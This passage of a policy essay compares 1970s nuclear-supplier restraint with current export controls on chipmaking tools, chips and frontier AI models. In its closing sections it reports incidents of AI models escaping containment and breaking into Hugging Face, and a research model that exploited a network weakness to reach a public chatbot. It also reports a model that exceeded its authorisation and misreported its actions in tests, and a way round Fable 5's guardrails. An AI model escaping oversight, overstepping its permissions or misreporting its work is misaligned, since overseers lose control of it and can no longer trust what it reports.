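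The new American rule on chipmaking machines exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls. The exemption avoided a confrontation with the two countries but left a gap wherever their controls were looser than the American ones.

### The MATCH Act

On 2 April 2026, members of both parties introduced a bill to close that gap. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would require American officials to negotiate matching controls with the allies. After 150 days, the United States would apply its own controls to equipment from any supplier country that had not adopted them. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if allies were taking concrete steps. The United States could lift its controls for an ally that complied, but would have to restore them if that ally later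 weakened its rules.

The House text covers every immersion DUV machine, whatever its performance, and several kinds of deposition and etching equipment. It would give Washington jurisdiction over foreign machines with any controlled American content. It also restricts servicing, including remote repairs, software updates, training and advice. It exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China. The law would expire after five years.

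The Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), an advocacy paper, argues that China has exploited the difference between American and allied rules to import hundreds of immersion machines from the Netherlands. These machines need constant servicing by ASML, so restricting servicing would affect equipment China already has. Supporters of the act also want to stop foreign toolmakers from keeping business their American competitors have to refuse.

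The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, as AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) records. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, negotiators made one concession to the toolmakers: the law would require companies to get American permission to service restricted machines, rather than ban servicing outright. Both houses still had to pass the defence bill.

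The Dutch government formally rejected the MATCH Act in November. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a visit to Beijing that his government was focused on preventing the bill from passing. *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (Xinhua, 2026), a Chinese state news agency report that relies on *Politico*, reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch at a meeting of European Union trade ministers on 30 November. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

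### What the toolmakers have lost so far

Silicon Semiconductor's *Dutch government updates export controls* reported in 2023 that ASML expected the first Dutch controls to have no material effect on its forecast for the year or on its longer-term plans. China then became a much bigger customer for ASML.

| Year | China's share of ASML's sales | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 15% | Equipment |
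| 2024 | 40% | Equipment |
| 2025 | 29.1% | All sales |
| 2026 (forecast) | About 20% | All sales |

Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+. The Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese factories now have at least 340 of them, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. Some of the purchases met ordinary demand from factories that make chips for cars and household goods. But IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that two memory-chip makers, CXMT and YMTC, bought enough machines for three years of expansion. This suggests that they were preparing for tighter rules.

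The fall in China's share since 2024 overstates ASML's recent losses in China. Other sources put the 2025 share at 27 or 33 per cent, probably because some count only equipment and others include servicing. If 29.1 per cent is correct, China accounted for about €9.5 billion of ASML's €32.7 billion in sales in 2025. ASML forecasts total sales of €44–45 billion for 2026, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). A 20 per cent share of that would be €8.8–9.0 billion, only about 6 per cent less than in 2025, while sales elsewhere would grow by roughly half because of demand for AI chips.

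The MATCH Act could cost ASML far more. IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk, including $1–1.5 billion from servicing. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, warned that a full ban on servicing could reduce revenue by 14–15 per cent, which would be more than €6 billion on the 2026 forecast. That is several times the usual estimate of servicing revenue, so his figure presumably includes lost sales of machines that Chinese customers would stop buying if ASML could not maintain them. The later change to the bill makes the worst case less likely, but how much less depends on how many licences Washington grants. Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials earn an even larger share of their revenue from China than ASML does, according to the Hindustan Times.

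ASML may be able to replace some of the lost business by selling to other customers, because it expects demand in 2027 and 2028 to exceed what it plans to produce. It cannot replace its Chinese service contracts this way, and customers elsewhere may not want the older DUV models that Chinese factories buy.

### Nvidia's H200 chips

While the United States was asking allies to restrict chipmaking machines, the Trump administration let the American company Nvidia sell finished AI chips to China. It allowed sales of the H200, which is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, case by case. IO+ reports that the US government took a quarter of the proceeds.

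Dutch critics complained that American companies kept getting exemptions while Washington pressed ASML to give up sales for security reasons. Bart Groothuis and Bernd Lange, two members of the European Parliament, were among those who argued that this selective enforcement could weaken European trust. Carter had faced a similar problem when American companies were building a reprocessing plant at Barnwell, and he deferred reprocessing in the United States partly for that reason.

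The American rule of 2022 restricted both advanced chips and the machines that make them on the same grounds, that China would use the chips for weapons and surveillance. It is hard to explain why that danger justifies a loss for ASML but not for Nvidia. There is a case for treating chips and machines differently, because Nvidia's chips go out of date within a few years and China would have to keep buying them, while a lithography machine can produce chips for much longer.

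Nvidia's H200 sales to China seem to have affected the allies' arguments more than their policies. The Netherlands kept its licensing rules, and its formal objections to the MATCH Act concern sovereignty and harm to ASML. The Dutch would probably have opposed the bill even if Nvidia had sold nothing to China.

By late 2026 Washington was also becoming stricter with Nvidia. The company said it had stopped selling licensed H200s, and Congress was preparing to add two more measures to the defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least eighteen months, and the Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a tracking mechanism.

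### Delay and self-reliance

The controls have made it harder for China to produce the most advanced chips. Low yields raise the cost of each working chip, and China may be reaching the limits of deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography. David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, told the Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with their current tools.

China has made little progress on replacing foreign lithography machines. Domestic companies meet only about 1 per cent of its need, according to *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institution. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October 2026 that Chinese lithography companies had made no significant progress and lacked motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). He has an interest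 in reassuring investors, but the CSIS figure supports his claim of little progress.

China has advanced faster with other machines. Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of the country's chip-equipment market rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. In December 2025 the government told factories to buy at least half of their equipment at home. CSIS still considers Chinese factories highly dependent on foreign equipment.

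It is hard to say how much of this progress the controls caused. Chinese leaders had wanted an independent chip industry for decades, and the American government cites this ambition as a reason for its rules. But a factory that cannot count on foreign equipment has a stronger reason to try a weaker local machine, and its orders help the local manufacturer improve. The controls have probably sped up China's effort to replace foreign equipment and slowed its production of advanced chips. Both effects can continue as long as China cannot replace foreign lithography machines.

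Supporters and opponents of the MATCH Act draw different conclusions from this evidence. Dassen argues that the bill would speed up the development of Chinese competitors. CSIS adds that the United States would lose influence over China if it sold less there, because China would no longer depend on Western equipment. Representative John Moolenaar, a sponsor of the bill, says that China will use the machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. The rule on buying domestically supports Moolenaar's view of China's intentions, but it does not show that a ban would leave ASML better off. Without one, the company could earn billions before a Chinese competitor was ready.

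Restricting servicing would probably take effect sooner than stopping new sales, because China has already stockpiled machines. IO+ reports that Chinese factories' yields would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. But Chinese companies might hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to learn how they work. India and Pakistan also acquired nuclear know-how through people as well as imported plants.

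A broad ban would also affect customers who have nothing to do with AI. China uses DUV machines to make about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which are common in cars and consumer electronics. It also supplies memory chips, which were already scarce in 2026. CSIS warns that disrupting CXMT and YMTC could raise prices for the American companies building AI data centres.

### Comparison with the nuclear suppliers

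Seven governments had to agree on the first nuclear guidelines, but controls on chipmaking equipment depend mainly on the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. The Netherlands alone can block sales of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. The trade in deposition and etching equipment is more like the reactor trade, because American and Japanese companies compete for the same customers and each side worries that the other will take its business. West German officials similarly suspected that American companies wanted the Brazilian reactor contract for themselves. The Dutch have less reason to suspect this in lithography, since no American company makes comparable machines.

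The three governments also have no equivalent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members adopt common guidelines by consensus. Instead, they made informal arrangements and then wrote separate national rules. The nearest existing body is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries, including Russia, coordinate controls on goods with military and civilian uses. It also works by consensus, so Russia could block new restrictions on China. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan each used national rules to control items outside the Wassenaar list, contrary to CSIS's claim that they cannot do so on their own. CSIS argues more convincingly that further controls would take time to legislate and that the Commerce Department has lost many of the experts who could negotiate them.

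The United States has stronger legal leverage over the toolmakers than it had over most nuclear suppliers. Withholding enriched uranium from Europe in the 1970s would have harmed the public as well as the exporters, and might have broken up NATO. The foreign direct product rule, by contrast, lets Washington target a single company's sales to a particular customer. Washington had similar leverage over the French reactor builder Framatome, but it relaxed its controls to win French cooperation. Under the MATCH Act, Washington would use access to American technology as a threat.

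This leverage may weaken if it leads companies to avoid American technology, just as European utilities turned to Urenco and Eurodif for fuel. Replacing American parts in a lithography machine would be difficult, but another interruption would give ASML and its suppliers more reason to try.

The Netherlands and Japan rely on American military protection, as West Germany did. CSIS reports concern that countries that resist the controls could face tariffs or lose access to American weapons and intelligence. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 let presidents renew Europe's exemption every year, whereas the MATCH Act allows only one delay of 90 days.

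Neither policy offered suppliers much compensation. The United States refused to repay Saint-Gobain for the lost South Korean plant, and under the House version of the MATCH Act, officials would only assess possible incentives for allies. The toolmakers are in a better position because their market is growing, and ASML has more customers than it can supply. France and West Germany gave up reprocessing sales just as reactor orders collapsed.

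Nuclear suppliers could also sell on condition that the buyer accepted inspections. No international agency inspects Chinese factories to check that imported machines make only civilian chips, and the American government had already concluded that it could not reliably separate civilian from military use. Suppliers of chipmaking equipment therefore have fewer options between selling a machine and refusing to sell it. The Dutch and Japanese licences are formally a type of conditioning, since exporters may still sell with permission. Refusing every licence for a type of machine would amount to renunciation. Ending service contracts that ASML has already signed would be closer to cancellation.

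The allied rules apply more broadly than the American ones. Dutch exporters need a licence for every destination outside the European Union, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Netherlands to introduce supplemental export controls for advanced semiconductor production equipment*. Japan's rules cover all countries, with a simpler procedure for 42 of them, according to Hogan Lovells' *Japan’s New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect*. This wording lets a government deny that it is singling out one customer, as did France's insistence that the nuclear guidelines treat NPT members and non-members alike. The MATCH Act names China, four other countries and a list of Chinese companies, so a government that adopted matching rules would find this much harder to deny.

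China can also retaliate in ways that Pakistan and Brazil could not. In 2023 it announced curbs on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need, which Nordot described as apparent retaliation. After the American rules of December 2024, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to Holland & Knight (2024). In 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip company, partly because of American pressure. China's response disrupted supplies so badly that Honda stopped production at plants in Mexico.

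New Chinese decrees in 2026 threatened heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. If the MATCH Act passes and the US government refuses ASML permission to service a machine, the company may have to break either American or Chinese law. China can also withhold materials that ASML's whole industry needs, which gives it more power over suppliers than customers had in the 1970s. Those customers could claim compensation for a cancelled sale but had little other leverage.

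## What the nuclear cases imply for restraint in AI

Advocates of international controls on artificial intelligence often look to nuclear history for a precedent. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has held up the IAEA as a guiding example, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), which rejects the comparison. The supplier cases suggest a more specific inference, that because governments once gave up profitable sales for security, they could do the same with AI. The record supports some parts of this inference better than others.

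- Governments gave up sales. France cancelled its contract with Pakistan, and both France and West Germany renounced further sales of reprocessing plants. But it was the buyer, South Korea, that gave up the other French plant, and West Germany kept its contract with Brazil.
- The sales were profitable. Reprocessing plants were worth little compared with reactors, and the market for reactors was collapsing anyway. No government gave up a contract on which its nuclear industry depended.
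- Security was the reason. This is probably true of France's decision on Pakistan, but West Germany acted mainly to ease a quarrel with its allies.
- AI is similar enough to nuclear technology for suppliers to behave in the same way.

Judging by the nuclear cases, governments can give up a small and dangerous part of a trade, usually under pressure, if the main business continues. Whether this applies to AI depends on how closely the conditions for the most capable AI models, and for the computing power that runs them, resemble those of the 1970s.

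| Condition in the 1970s | Frontier models | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| A shocking event | Partly | Hardly, since no exported chips were involved |
| A dangerous item separate from the main business | Partly, as long as guardrails work | For the chip industry, but not for sellers of AI chips |
| Few suppliers | Only for the most advanced closed models | Yes, for now |
| A patron with leverage | Over American firms | Over allies, but much less over China |
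| A substitute to sell | Yes | Yes |

### A shocking event

India's nuclear test in 1974 led to the suppliers' talks, but by itself it did not stop new sales such as the French plant for Pakistan. Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* similarly argues that it is too simple to say the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It adds that nothing comparable has demonstrated an existential threat from AI.

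The nearest equivalent so far came in July 2026. Two OpenAI models escaped containment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. OpenAI and Anthropic later disclosed other incidents. By the autumn the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI companies, and six companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but neither step restricted any sale.

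The two shocks also point to different remedies. India's test showed that exports could be dangerous. The models that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from their own developer, which is a reason to control how companies build and test AI but not much of a reason to refuse foreign customers.

### Something dangerous that a seller can withhold

France could refuse to sell reprocessing plants and still sell reactors. Anthropic tried a similar separation in June 2026. Its Mythos 5 model was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The company released Fable 5, a similar model with guardrails, to the public. Ghaffary and Eastland explain in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that when a user asks Fable about certain subjects in cybersecurity or biology, a less capable model answers instead.

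On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Its other models stayed available. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that Amazon had found what the government considered a way round the guardrails, which would give Fable the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. The government let selected organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic promised to address the security risks.

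The episode shows that a government can withhold a frontier model while the rest of the business continues, at least for a few weeks. It also shows that the separation between the two is fragile, because a user who defeats a model's guardrails may get the abilities the seller meant to withhold, whereas a customer cannot turn a power reactor into a reprocessing plant by operating it differently.

For computing power, the dangerous item is easier to identify. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) cites an estimate that the best AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Measured by number of chips rather than value, most of the trade could continue without them. But AI chips are the main business of a company such as Nvidia, and asking it to give up a large market for them is more like asking Kraftwerk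 Union to give up reactors.

### Few suppliers

Belfield finds the supply chain for advanced AI chips more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips each depend on one to three companies. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

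Suppose again that each supplier independently refuses nine requests out of ten. A buyer with three possible sellers then has a 27 per cent chance of finding one that agrees. With six sellers the chance is 47 per cent, and with 59 the buyer is almost certain to find one. Allied governments do not decide independently, so the buyer's chances may be lower if they coordinate.

The advantage may not last. AI Frontiers argues that Chinese companies can eventually replicate the technology and that smugglers have already brought large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China.

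Models are harder to control because they are easy to copy. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from April 2025, describes models as "infinitely replicable software". A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, lets anyone with suitable hardware run it, modify it and pass it on. After that, refusing a customer no longer keeps the model from them. Only models that companies keep on their own servers have few suppliers, and a customer who is refused access to one may find a slightly weaker published model good enough.

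Restraint by the leading country can also encourage new suppliers. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and urges other countries to build frontier models together to protect their sovereignty and security. The June export order, which cut off allies as well as rivals, strengthened the case for doing so. President Emmanuel Macron of France welcomed the American recognition that these models could be dangerous but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore*. The American fuel stoppage of 1974 gave European governments a similar reason to build their own enrichment plants.

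### A patron with leverage

The United States has leverage over allied makers of chipmaking equipment, as it had over South Korea in 1975. It has much less over China, which does not rely on American protection and is trying to do without American technology.

The leading suppliers of frontier models are mostly American, so pressure on them has to come mainly from their own government. The US government showed in June that it can apply it quickly. OpenAI also delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave access to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Ghaffary and Eastland report doubts about whether export law can regulate access to a model at all.

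No outside power can press Washington in the way Washington pressed Seoul. If the American government does not want restraint, allies have little with which to change its mind. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI.)

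### A substitute to sell

France could offer to reprocess a customer's fuel at La Hague instead of selling it a plant. AI companies can likewise let customers use a model over the internet without giving them the weights. The companies can then watch for misuse, change the guardrails or close an account, none of which is possible once a customer has its own copy. Selling access is already an ordinary business, so AI companies can more easily sell a service in place of the technology itself than most nuclear suppliers could in the 1970s.

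A seller of computing power can rent out time in a data centre in its own country. Belfield also describes chips with limited networking, which customers could not link into the large clusters that frontier training needs. Suppliers could sell these chips to countries that were not allowed to buy ordinary ones.

However, the service itself can be dangerous. A customer of the La Hague reprocessing plant had to wait for France to return its plutonium, but a customer who gets around a model's guardrails receives the harmful answer at once.

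### Giving up exports and giving up development

The nuclear suppliers mostly gave up exports rather than their own development. France stopped selling reprocessing plants but expanded its own, and the countries with nuclear weapons kept them. Carter's deferral of commercial reprocessing was the closest any government came to giving up development, but the United States lost little by it and no other major nuclear power copied it.

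Many of the dangers that worry AI researchers do not depend on exports. A model that escapes its developer's control can do harm before the developer sells it to anyone. A ban on foreign sales would leave the developer free to build a more capable model for use at home. Export restraint like that of the 1970s could keep a dangerous capability from some customers, but it would not slow the companies that produce it.

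Arms control between the superpowers is a better precedent for limits on development, because each side accepted limits on what it could have. It is also more demanding, because each side has to be able to check on the other. Belfield notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up agreements during the Cold War. The agreements the two governments reached in the early 1970s relied on satellites, other remote sensing and intelligence. He thinks large data centres would be easy to detect, but finding one does not reveal what its owner is training there.

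### What AI companies have held back

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had sometimes gone beyond its assigned task without asking permission, and had failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and communicating with users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

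OpenAI gave up some revenue by this decision. Nobody outside the company can say how much, but the loss was probably modest, because the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, and a spokesperson said that more models would follow soon. OpenAI's safety and commercial motives are also hard to separate. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is both a safety problem and a poor product, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny for the Hugging Face break-in. The nuclear suppliers' choice of what to stop selling is ambiguous for the same reason, since reprocessing plants were both dangerous and cheap.

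OpenAI's separate decision to pause some of its training and testing came closer to restraint in development. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline exploited a network weakness during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then paused other training and testing of its most capable models. According to EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat*, it resumed on 1 October, so the pause lasted at most eleven days. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the resumption on 24 October, after the company announced it.

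OpenAI's lasting change was to stop giving its most advanced models live internet access during training, although the company says such access is useful for teaching them to browse. The restriction is to remain until safeguards improve. OpenAI adopted it without waiting for competitors, but it gave up only a training method and kept the models.

Anthropic moved away from restraint in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor said the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

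AI companies that pause development could be undercut by competitors, as nuclear suppliers feared they would be. A company that is six months ahead of its nearest rival can pause for three and still be ahead when it resumes. If it leads by only one month, the same pause leaves it two months behind, and customers can already buy a comparable model from someone else. If the rival is less careful, the pause may make the world less safe.

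If every company adopts the same rule, at most one would have to pause, because at most one can have a significant lead over all the others. In a close race, none would have to pause, even though that is when companies are most tempted to cut corners on safety. Each company would also judge the size of its own lead and have a commercial reason to underestimate it.

The nuclear suppliers negotiated common rules, and France renounced reprocessing sales before West Germany had agreed to follow. AI executives have also begun to ask for coordination. In September leaders of Anthropic called on developers to slow down, and Altman endorsed the idea. Such a call requires no sacrifice from the companies until they agree on what each will stop doing and how the others can check.

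### The White House accord and the dialogue with China

The agreements governments have reached so far do not require companies to give up sales or development. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Two law firm publications, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), describe four layers of control. Companies are to monitor their models during training and deployment, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have independent board members review the results. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement.

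On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to have their internal teams and auditors in place by the end of December and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also aim for a board committee to review compliance by that date.

The London suppliers' guidelines were voluntary too, but governments could apply them through export law and had agreed not to undermine one another's measures against a buyer that broke the rules. The accord commits companies only to supervising themselves. If an auditor found a model unsafe and its developer withheld it, a competitor could still take the business.

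The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Before the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the summit included this.

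Rivals can cooperate against the spread of a technology while competing in it themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union both had an interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a "tacit partnership" between them, which led to negotiations in 1965 and the NPT three years later. The US dialogue with China on AI covers accidents and military command, but neither government has yet proposed joint limits on what they supply to other countries.

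### Proposals for an AI suppliers' group

Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the NPT, is one of the most detailed proposals. An international AI agency would set safety standards and check whether countries regulated frontier AI properly. Members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that passed. This resembles full-scope safeguards because the condition would cover a country's whole system for regulating frontier AI, not just the imported chips.

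The plan would begin with a registry of advanced chips, which could work at first with reports from only six companies. Random audits would follow, and then security features in the chips themselves. One feature would verify a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded challenge, since replies from farther away take longer. Members would withhold chips from countries outside the system only in the last phase.

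The best argument for the plan is that AI chips soon go out of date, so a country that broke the agreement would lose access to each new generation. A country that bought a reprocessing plant, by contrast, could expel the inspectors and keep the plant. The plan would also let China regain access to chips by accepting verification, an option the existing controls do not offer.

Belfield acknowledges that the plan would encourage smuggling and domestic chip industries, might antagonise China, and could create a divide like the one between countries with and without nuclear weapons. Writing in September 2024, he answered that existing export controls already create much the same incentives and that smuggling was small. AI Frontiers later described large-scale smuggling, which weakens his reply. The divide may be harder to overcome. Buyers would probably accept inspection more readily if the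 same agency could also inspect American companies, but the US government has so far preferred to let American companies police themselves.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something closer to the London suppliers' group at the G7 summit in France in June 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that he proposed cooperation, without China, on structured access to frontier models and on trade in chips and critical components. People familiar with the talks said the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition.

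A small group of friendly governments could agree sooner than a large one, as Kissinger reasoned in 1974, but his group of nuclear suppliers included the Soviet Union. An AI group without China could control the best chips, since its members make them. It could do less to restrict models, because a customer it refused might turn to a Chinese model.

In May, OpenAI endorsed a body that would include China, which The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) describes as a formal multilateral framework under American leadership. Including China would close the largest gap in supply but make strict rules harder to agree on, as France's membership did in 1975. Hassabis has suggested a more limited, industry-funded group that would work with government to review frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats. Peers reports in *Hassabis' AI Standards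 Idea Gets Support* that Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the idea. They would have found it easier to support than a suppliers' group, since a review does not by itself require anyone to give up a market.

### The case against the nuclear analogy

AI Frontiers offers three main objections. First, AI is useful in almost every industry, while nuclear technology has few uses. Second, AI has no scarce ingredient like plutonium or enriched uranium that suppliers can withhold. Third, a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, whereas AI becomes more valuable by degrees. The article calls the nuclear regime an "export cartel", which can work only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere.

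The objection about scarcity matters most to a suppliers' group, but it misdescribes the nuclear case. Countries have to produce plutonium and enriched uranium, whereas the article treats them as raw materials found in a few places. The suppliers restricted the plants and know-how needed to produce them, which India and Pakistan acquired anyway. The controls delayed proliferation, and export controls on AI can also gain time, according to AI Frontiers.

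The objection remains strong for models. Pakistan needed years to turn stolen designs into working centrifuges, but a thief who copied a model's weights could run it as soon as suitable chips were available. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions that defenders have one small advantage, because the largest models take up terabytes and someone may notice an unauthorised copy being transferred out.

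General restrictions on AI are expensive because it has so many uses, which is a good reason not to apply nuclear-style rules to ordinary software. Proposals such as Belfield's avoid much of the cost by covering only the most advanced chips. But the frontier keeps moving, and if a model a year behind it can already do serious harm, controls on the newest chips come too late. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* judges that American chip controls have worked reasonably well, but says that even leading supporters do not expect them to keep China from developing frontier models.

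Delay is less decisive for AI than for nuclear weapons because AI's value is a matter of degree. During a five-year delay, Pakistan had no nuclear weapon at all, whereas a country two years behind in AI still has a useful system. Partial controls can still reduce particular dangers, for example by giving defenders time to repair software before a model that can attack it becomes common. AI Frontiers concedes that a breakthrough to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make AI more like the bomb.

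The critics recommend standards bodies instead, such as those for aviation and telecommunications. These bodies suit products that everyone will have and needs to use safely. They are less useful for deciding whether to supply a dangerous capability at all, which is what nuclear suppliers had to decide in the 1970s.

Time may be a more serious problem than any of these differences. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the nuclear regime took decades to build and still has gaps. The suppliers did not agree on full-scope safeguards until 1992. Commercial AI chips and models go through many generations in that much time.
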